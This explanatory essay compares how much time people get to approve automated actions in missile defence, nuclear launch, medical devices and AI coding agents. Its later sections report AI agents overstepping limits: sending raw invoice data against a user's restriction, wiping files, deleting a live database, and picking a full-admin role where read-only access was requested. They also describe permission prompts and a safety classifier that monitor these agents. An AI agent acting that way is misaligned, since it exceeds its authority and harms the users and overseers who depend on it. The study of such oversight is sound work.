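Five minutes is a long time in air defence, and a quicker override might at least have protected the other aircraft. The Gettysburg's watch team had little to help them judge what they were seeing. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The team did not understand when that night's strike would take place or how the aircraft would return. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they had to identify friendly aircraft without knowing where to expect them.

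### Golden Dome's sliding scale

Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, would involve these decisions on a much larger scale. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs it. It will combine existing radars and interceptors with new ones, including interceptors in orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible* (2025) reported that Guetlein made the command-and-control network his first priority. The first large tests focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

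In September 2026, Guetlein said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but that the system could rely increasingly on automation if the threat accelerated (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). A year earlier, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, had gone further and argued that the system must make its decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

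The interceptors in orbit have the least time to act. They can hit a missile only while its engine is burning, and only if they are passing within range. Large long-range missiles burn for roughly three to five minutes. Suppose one burns for 180 seconds. Satellites take 45 seconds to detect it and confirm its track, processing and display take another 5, and the nearest interceptor needs 110 to reach it. That leaves 20 seconds for a person to decide whether to fire. If the nearest interceptor needs 130 seconds, the person has no time to decide.

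Faster software recovers only a little of this time. The Pentagon wants an AI tool that would identify missile and space threats and display a result within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Cutting the delay from five seconds to two would give the person in the example 23 seconds instead of 20.

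Twenty seconds might be enough for one yes-or-no decision about the whole attack, but not for a decision on every shot. At five seconds each, one person could approve only four shots, and Gopalaswamy and Dant expect hundreds of launches in a large attack, each within reach of several interceptors. Some apparent launches may be decoys or debris. The computer has to work out which interceptor should target which missile, and which missiles to leave for defences further along their path.

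Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Let Vⱼ be the damage that missile j will do if it gets through, and pᵢⱼ the chance that interceptor i destroys it. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the expected damage is

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ),

where the product covers only the interceptors sent against missile j. The aim is to find the assignment that makes the total smallest. With 100 interceptors, each of which could go to any of 50 missiles or stay in reserve, there are 51¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so even a computer usually has to settle for a good one.

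Suppose one missile is heading for a city valued at 10 and another for an airfield valued at 6, and there are two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. Firing one at each missile gives an expected loss of 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. Firing both at the missile heading for the city gives 0.9 + 6 = 6.9. But if someone has entered 2 for the airfield instead of 6, the expected losses become 3.6 and 2.9, so the computer leaves the airfield undefended.

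Doing nothing in this example would lose 16 or 12, and every assignment is better than that. The separation condition therefore holds, and a commander can safely approve firing without knowing which assignment the computer will choose. But the choice of assignment determines whether the people at the airfield get any protection. That decision belongs to whoever set the values, so the values need as much human attention as the order to fire.

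The condition also depends on the tracks being real attacks. While a missile is still under thrust, its path does not yet show where it will land, and the launch might be a test or carry a satellite. Shooting down another country's rocket by mistake could start a war.

### Who moves the slider?

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they object that Guetlein has described a slider without deciding who moves it. Someone has to judge that the threat has accelerated, and someone has to decide which engagements the system may then start alone. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. Guetlein's description, as Gopalaswamy and Dant report it, does not cover these points.

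They are right that this is the central decision, because moving the slider switches on a mode in which nobody will judge most of the individual shots. If a person moves it, they must do so before the attack reaches its peak, and in a surprise attack the system would start at its slowest setting. If software moves it when sensor readings pass a threshold, a human made the decision when choosing that threshold, perhaps years before. An enemy could then try to stay just below the threshold, or cross it on purpose so that the system fires interceptors at decoys.

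The F/A-18 shootdown also shows that an officer may change one setting without remembering how the others are set. This danger is easy to miss when automation is described as a "slider", and a system with many degrees of automation has more combinations of settings to remember than Patriot had.

Leaving the decision to act with humans has drawbacks too. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them, but nobody there had the authority to act, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. There was plenty of time, so faster machines would not have solved the problem. A month later, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived at about the same time as a friendly drone, and the base did not fire an interceptor.

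Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write and rehearse the rules long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection with no person involved. This shows that people can prepare an automatic response well, but Golden Dome is a harder case. A false interception could have much worse results than a false siren, which sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Israel has also rehearsed its rules against thousands of real launches, while no country has ever faced the kind of attack that Golden Dome must handle.

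They also complain that the government has been buying sensors and interceptors but has issued no contract for the rules that connect them. They want a neutral company to integrate this part so that no single supplier controls it. They write partly from inside the industry that would get the work. Still, buying the weapons first makes it more likely that the weapons' requirements will determine the firing rules.

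### Nuclear launch decisions

A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles may also have only minutes to answer yes or no, but in this case people prepare the means beforehand. American military planners work out targets, weapons and timing in peacetime and arrange them as a set of options. An officer who stays near the president carries a summary of them. The president chooses an option, or none, without needing any other official's agreement, and proves their identity with a code.

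The plan already exists when the president approves an attack, so someone could study its consequences in advance. This removes one problem with dividing the two decisions, that of approving an attack whose form a machine will choose later. But a president who first reads the options during an alert will have to rely on the planners who chose them and on whoever explains them.

A missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take less than half that. Detecting the missile, checking the warning, assembling advisers and sending the order take up much of that time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

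If nobody answers, nothing launches, because launching on a false alarm might kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Real attacks are so rare that an alarm is far more likely to be false. Never firing would therefore do better than firing at every alarm, and the risk of a late answer is little reason not to ask a person.

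Scharre's *Army of None* opens with such an alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet satellite system, reported an American missile launch, and then several more. Soviet forces were on alert because they had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

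Petrov used knowledge of how a real attack would look, which Oko lacked. Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, he could also compare Oko's warning with data from a second, independent sensor. He was not certain, and another officer might have passed the alarm on.

The six minutes are partly a matter of choice. A president has to decide that quickly only if the plan is to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later, so a government that relies on them can wait to see whether the warheads are real. The crew of a Patriot battery has no similar fallback that would let it wait.

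## What do medical alarms and automatic defibrillators show?

Medical devices differ in how much of an emergency decision they leave to people. A bedside monitor can only sound an alarm, while an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without human approval. Several devices between these extremes treat the same heart rhythm, so their results are easier to compare than those of cars or missiles.

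### Alarms that only call for help

A monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading passes a limit. It cannot treat the patient, so a nurse or doctor decides both whether to act and how. If nobody comes, the patient gets no help.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced over 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off a false alarm. Even among the 168 true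 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

An alarm can also be accurate and still useless. For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and their co-workers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Nearly all of the 11,745 alarms were valid (HealthDay, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time*, 2017), but only 50 required action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Study*).

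Nurses reached the patients who needed them in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal rhythms, and faster when no family member was at the bedside. They also slowed a little with every hour of a shift. Much of the delay therefore came from nurses sensibly prioritizing alarms, not from inattention, although an average over 50 alarms could hide a few dangerously late responses.

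Sometimes the sorting fails. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators blamed *alarm fatigue*, in which staff exposed to constant alarms stop noticing them. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a US government database over four years. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had received 98 reports of alarm-related harm between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, noted that such events are underreported. These figures also include cases where someone had switched an alarm off or set it wrongly, so they don't measure fatigue alone.

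### Why a more sensitive alarm can delay help

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they consider a missed emergency worse than a false alarm, as *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) explains. But emergencies are rare, so lowering the threshold tends to add many more false alarms than real ones, which affects how people respond to alarms.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), volunteers did a tracking task and earned money for tracking accurately and for answering warnings quickly. When most warnings were true, they answered fast. When few were true, they mostly answered slowly. Between these extremes, they sometimes answered fast and sometimes slowly. Given the bonuses and penalties, this was close to the best possible strategy. Telling people to be more vigilant is therefore unlikely to help much,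 because they lose something each time they drop their other work for a false alarm.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how 138 students responded when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true.

Suppose a ward has 100 emergencies a year. With a high threshold, its monitors catch 90 of them and give 30 false alarms, so 75% of alarms are true. With a low threshold, they catch 98 but give 294 false alarms, so only 25% are true. If nurses answer alarms at the same rates as Bliss's students and cannot tell real ones from false ones, the share of emergencies that they answer is

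0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% with the high threshold, and

0.98 × 0.25 = 24.5% with the low threshold.

The more sensitive monitors catch eight more emergencies, but the nurses answer 43 fewer. Even if the nurses answer every alarm, they may take longer to respond. If a lower threshold sounds the alarm 40 seconds earlier but the nurse takes two minutes longer to come, help arrives 80 seconds later.

The nurses in Philadelphia evidently could tell many of the alarms apart, so this calculation would be too pessimistic for them. The danger is greatest when a real emergency sets off the same sound as dozens of harmless events. (People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may face a similar problem.)

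Hospitals can reduce alarms fairly easily. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% removed 43% of the alarms that needed no action. The study reported no loss of safety, but missed emergencies are so rare that a study of ordinary size could easily fail to detect a small increase.

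Getting staff to respond better is harder. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default alarm limits and ordinary training did not do enough to relieve alarm fatigue in one unit. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two Israeli units that let nurses set the limits. In the children's unit, the share of monitor alarms that got any visible reaction rose from 65% to 69%, which could be chance. For the adult unit, the paper's abstract gives an unchanged 50%, but its detailed results show a fall from 64% to 45%. The study had no comparison group, and a war began nearby in the month the training started, so the new policy may not have caused the fall.

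Two other approaches look more promising. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a controlled study from 2026, found that nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often, had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a wearable device that helped nurses sort alarms in a simulated ward, where only three alarms in thirty mattered. The typical nurse reached those patients more than twice as fast with the device. Neither study shows how long the benefit lasts. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* and found too little evidence to say which measures work best or whether improvements persist.

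### Is the button on a public defibrillator worth having?

In *ventricular fibrillation*, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the person loses consciousness within seconds. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) cite a success rate of 85% for a shock in the first minute and a 10% drop in survival for each further minute without treatment. Help often comes late. Only about eight in 100 people whom English emergency services try to resuscitate outside hospital live to go home, according to NIHR's *Use of public defibrillators linked to out of hospital cardiac arrest survival*.

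Four kinds of defibrillator divide the decision differently:

| Device | Who makes the go/no-go decision | Decision window | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic public device | A bystander, on the machine's advice | A few minutes, with the chance of survival falling throughout | No shock |
| Fully automatic public device | The machine, once a bystander has attached it | The same few minutes, but the shock comes about 20 seconds after analysis begins | Shock |
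| Wearable device | The machine, unless the patient holds a button | Usually under a minute from detection to shock | Shock |
| Implanted device | The machine, under settings a doctor has chosen | From a few seconds to about a minute, depending on the rhythm and settings | Shock, without any question to the patient |

The names of defibrillators can mislead. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* explains that an "automated" external defibrillator only advises a shock, while an "automatic" one delivers it. Stations and offices usually have the automated kind. With either, a bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest and the machine analyses the heart rhythm. If a shock can treat that rhythm, the automated device charges and tells the bystander to press a button.

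Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 recordings from real emergencies. The machines detected 99% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and correctly advised against a shock for 98% of the rhythms that did not need one. They advised a shock 1,091 times and were wrong in 44 of these, more often because of how someone used the device than because of the device itself. In 59 cases the advised shock was not given, usually because the operator failed to deliver it, but sometimes because people removed the device or pressed the "off" button.

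The published totals also allow a rough test of the human step. No shock was given for 67 treatable rhythms. The machine had wrongly advised against a shock in 26 of those cases, so in the other 41 it had correctly advised a shock that nobody delivered. Of the 59 advised shocks that were not delivered, the other 18 must have been unnecessary. The human step therefore stopped 18 of the 44 unnecessary shocks the machine advised (41%) and 41 of the 1,047 necessary ones (4%).

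That is a fairly good record of telling necessary shocks from unnecessary ones, but necessary shocks were far more common. On these numbers, the button does more good than harm only if an unnecessary shock is at least 2.3 times as harmful as a missed one. It is much more likely that a missed shock is more harmful, because the patient can die without it, whereas only two of the wrongly advised shocks changed the patient's rhythm. Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic devices might prevent most of the errors. They could not prevent all of them, since a bystander can also remove or switch off an automatic device.

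The main argument for the button is that the bystander can see whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine cannot detect, but people use this information poorly. In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008), volunteers treated a manikin while another person touched its arm. With the fully automatic device, both people were clear of the manikin at the moment of the shock in 34% of cases, compared with 18% for the semi-automatic one. The automatic device gave extra instructions, which may explain the difference. *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, another simulation, found that 85 of 90 users did not clear other people away before the shock.

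Removing the shock button from a defibrillator doesn't necessarily save time. Beckers and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students on a manikin. Without training, they took 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic device and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one. A short lecture a week later cut these times to 55 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic device had a built-in delay of three seconds, which explains only part of the gap. After the lecture, three of its users still failed because they looked for a shock button and switched the device off. Pressing a button is easy on a manikin, so the test could not show how many people would hesitate to shock a dying stranger.

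Most rhythm alarms from hospital monitors are false, while 96% of the defibrillators' shock advice was right, even though both devices read a similar electrical signal. Movement is one reason, but the main one is that people attach defibrillators only to someone who has collapsed. In Zijlstra's recordings, about 324 of every 1,000 analyses involved a treatable rhythm. At an error rate of 2%, the other 676 would produce about 14 false detections. If a machine with the same error rate checked 1,000 recordings from patients sitting up in bed, it would produce about 20 false detections and probably no true ones. Deciding whether to attach the pads is therefore an important go decision, and it prevents far more needless shocks than deciding whether to press the button.

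### Wearable and implanted defibrillators

Doctors prescribe wearable defibrillators for people whose risk may be temporary, for example in the weeks after a heart attack. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates and then sounds a siren. A conscious patient can delay the shock by holding down a pair of buttons. If the patient passes out and lets go, the vest delivers the shock.

This veto window is unusually good because a patient's failure to respond is evidence that they need a shock. Someone in ventricular fibrillation soon cannot hold a button, so a person who keeps holding it almost certainly doesn't need an immediate shock. A guard's failure to respond, by contrast, is not evidence of whether there is a fire. The test is still imperfect because a patient may sleep through the siren during a false alarm, and some dangerous rhythms leave people conscious for a while.

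The WEARIT-II registry (2015) followed 2,000 American patients, of whom 22 received a shock they needed and 10 received one they didn't. Patients used the button to hold off the shock in most of the longer episodes of fast rhythm. The randomised VEST trial (2018) gave the vest to about 1,500 people who had just had a heart attack. Within 90 days, 1.3% of them received an appropriate shock and 0.6% an inappropriate one. The vest did not clearly reduce sudden deaths, which occurred in 1.6% of those assigned to wear it and 2.4% of the others. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, 12 were wearing it at the time. Patients missed shocks far more often because they had taken off the vest than because they held the button too long.

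An implanted defibrillator does not have this problem, but it gives the patient no chance to object. A doctor programs in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, and a shock is painful and frightening to someone who is awake. Unnecessary treatment therefore harms an awake patient more than a person who has already collapsed.

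The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) compared three settings in 1,500 patients. With the usual setting, the device treated rhythms above 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, and very fast ones after one second. With the second, it ignored anything below 200 beats. With the third, it waited a full minute if the heart was beating at 170 to 199 beats, and 12 seconds at 200 to 249. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients on the usual setting had at least one unnecessary treatment, compared with 4% on the high-rate setting and 5% on the delayed one. (Most of these treatments were bursts of rapid pacing, not shocks.)

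Deaths also fell, from 6.6% with the usual setting to 3.2% with the high-rate one and 4.3% with the delayed one, although the last difference could be chance. In this trial, having the device wait longer sharply reduced false activations without human input, and apparently without increasing deaths. Designers of emergency brakes face the same choice about how long to wait.

### Insulin pumps

Low blood sugar in someone with diabetes usually develops over many minutes, so a person who is awake has time to eat something. At night, the same person may sleep through an alarm and be unable to make a decision, even though there is enough time for one.

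In 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues reported a trial of a pump that stops delivering insulin when blood sugar falls to a preset limit. The pump sounds an alarm, and the wearer can restart the insulin. If the wearer stays asleep, delivery resumes after two hours. For three months, the trial followed 247 people prone to low blood sugar at night. Those with the automatic stop had 1.5 such episodes a week, compared with 2.2 among people whose pumps lacked it, and their long-term blood sugar did not get worse. All four people who had severe episodes were in the comparison group.

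Stopping insulin briefly is a mild step. After 1,438 night-time stops that ran for the full two hours, the average sensor reading was within the normal range. If the sensor is wrong, the usual result is somewhat high blood sugar for a few hours. Giving extra insulin by mistake is more dangerous, because it can cause the severe low blood sugar that the pump is supposed to prevent.

Newer insulin pumps nevertheless raise and lower the dose every few minutes within set limits. In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, the share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% for the 112 people who used such a pump, and stayed at 59% for the 56 people who adjusted their own pumps. One person with an automatic pump developed a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood after the tubing failed, a fault that no dosing software could correct. Users still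 tell these pumps when they are about to eat and approve the mealtime dose, because a glucose sensor can't detect a meal before it begins.

All of these devices have advantages over many other machines because they read a narrow signal that engineers can test against thousands of recordings with known answers, and they choose from a very small set of treatments. Patients with vests, implants and pumps have also usually agreed to automatic treatment beforehand, whereas a stranger who collapses in a station hasn't, although nearly anyone would want the shock.

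### AI advice in a trauma room

A doctor treating a badly injured child must combine many kinds of information, and the right answer may stay uncertain even afterwards. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help with such decisions. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors, and other trained staff from six American health systems. Each participant worked through 12 deliberately borderline simulated cases based on real patients. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure.

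In three cases the participants had no help. In three others, a display organised the information as it arrived and highlighted abnormal readings. In the remaining six, the display did the same and, once the report had ended, also recommended what to do. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no help. With organised information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither display slowed people down. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations to organised information works better than the information alone.

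The timing of the answers is another reason for caution, because it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of the recommendations may have come from chance or from differences between the cases. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers chosen before the end of the report were correct 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, even though the two displays were the same up to that point. After seeing a recommendation, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 16 of 408 decisions.

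Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the AI would have less information and would probably be wrong more often. Mastrianni and colleagues see this trade-off as a basic obstacle in emergencies, where doctors and software learn the facts at about the same time.

Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted the advice. Eighteen said they had considered it, and some valued being made to stop and think. Twelve ignored it. Several worried about the legal consequences of overruling the software, and one junior surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Wrong recommendations led participants to abandon a correct answer only twice, but the experiment carried no legal risk.

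## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one catch the dangerous ones?

In a test of 1,053 people who approved an AI agent's actions one by one, about one in seven caught the dangerous ones. The doctors in the trauma experiment each made twelve hard decisions, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions in a session, nearly all about harmless steps. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer.

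### Approving the valves one at a time

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The user types a request, such as "fix the failing test". A language model picks an action, and a surrounding program, the *harness*, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. Before some actions, the harness displays the command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual setting that lets the agent read files freely but stops it before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

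The user approves each action before the agent takes it, usually without a deadline, so the time pressure comes from the user's own wish to get the work done. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work. One said that approval prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The user sets the goal when typing the request, and nearly all the later approval prompts concern how the agent carries it out. Unlike the guard in the server room, who didn't have to approve each valve, the user has to approve these steps one at a time.

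A person who approves each of an agent's actions has not necessarily approved their combined result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed sending files, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt reveals that the file contains raw rows.

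Even a single command can be hard to judge from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so in one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. Someone who sees only the command can't tell which will happen, which was also the problem with the guard's "extinguish fire" button.

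### What people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The change affected only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's *classifier*, a model that judges whether a command should run, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

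The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but it may not explain all of it, because the testers who got through fifty prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

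Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with its classifier. The testers had less reason to read carefully because none of their own work was at stake, and they knew less than a project's owner would about which files mattered. The published results also omit how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. These problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but people working on their own projects might well catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

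Anthropic's best-known figure is weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% that the company reported earlier in 2026. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. (The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't accept everything.)

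People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those. They spent about 142 seconds each on the prompts, or roughly eight seconds per prompt.

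This task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the day ended after 18 prompts. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Even so, about 35% of them let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and as many let it read private messages. Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them probably wanted the call made.

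Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison can't show that the setting caused the difference, because it covers only flagged sessions and people choose which setting to use. Some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

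### Reading less, then switching off

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of developers, in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate such habits.

However, 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, their inattention to other prompts may be sensible, as it was for the nurses who ignored most alarms but hurried to those for lethal rhythms. The testers' results are less reassuring, because they missed a clearly dangerous command. Permission prompts also tend to look alike whatever the action, while a hospital monitor can use a distinct sound for a lethal rhythm.

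Many users turn off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all permission checks off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a type of command that can do almost anything on a computer.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by wiping a drive or leaking a password. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do, and some reports involved both. People rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented, so these numbers can't show how often approval works. They do suggest that frequent prompts can make a system less safe by driving people to switch them off.

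### More evidence, slower answers

Approval prompts could also show more information. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
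| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows a quote of the user's original restriction and a single summary of what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the summary shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The user must judge whether that breaks the restriction.

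Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the gain from organising them better is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the last screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, with a plausible range from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also seemed to save about five seconds per decision, so more safety need not always take more time. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last screen was no better than the log, and people approved 7 of the 30 unsafe requests with each.

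With the best screen, people spent 16.9 seconds longer on a typical decision than with the shortest one, and approved 31 fewer of every 100 unsafe requests. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how rare unsafe requests are and how much damage they would do. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, the better screen prevents one unsafe approval for every 325 requests or so, which takes about an hour and a half of extra reading. If one in a thousand is unsafe, preventing one takes about fifteen hours. That is worthwhile if the mistake would wipe a company's database, but not if it would delete a file that has a backup. People would also refuse a few more harmless requests with the better screen, but the agent can often find another way to do the work.

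This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the better screen. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them a good reason to keep reading. Someone who has seen three hundred harmless requests in a row may stop reading the extra information and go back to answering quickly. The study was also small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

A prompt that shows only the command also omits some facts about what the command will do. Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment and records what it changes. An AI reviewer then reads a short report of the effects and keeps or undoes the changes. In one set of tests, an innocent-looking command started a tool that could cause harm. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with this system, and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, most of which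 judge a command by its text. The new system blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was safe.

The reviewer in that test was a model, so the result does not show that people would do as well with the same report. But reading the command more carefully would not have revealed what was inside the tool. The method also can't undo an email or a payment, so the system cuts the network connection while a command runs.

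### The classifier that replaces the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default in Claude Code, under the name *auto mode*. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a fast yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons step by step before making the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of earlier commands. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

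When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. Inaction is therefore still the default when no one answers, but only in the few cases that reach a person.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. A person could have caught it too, but only if they knew what that role permits.

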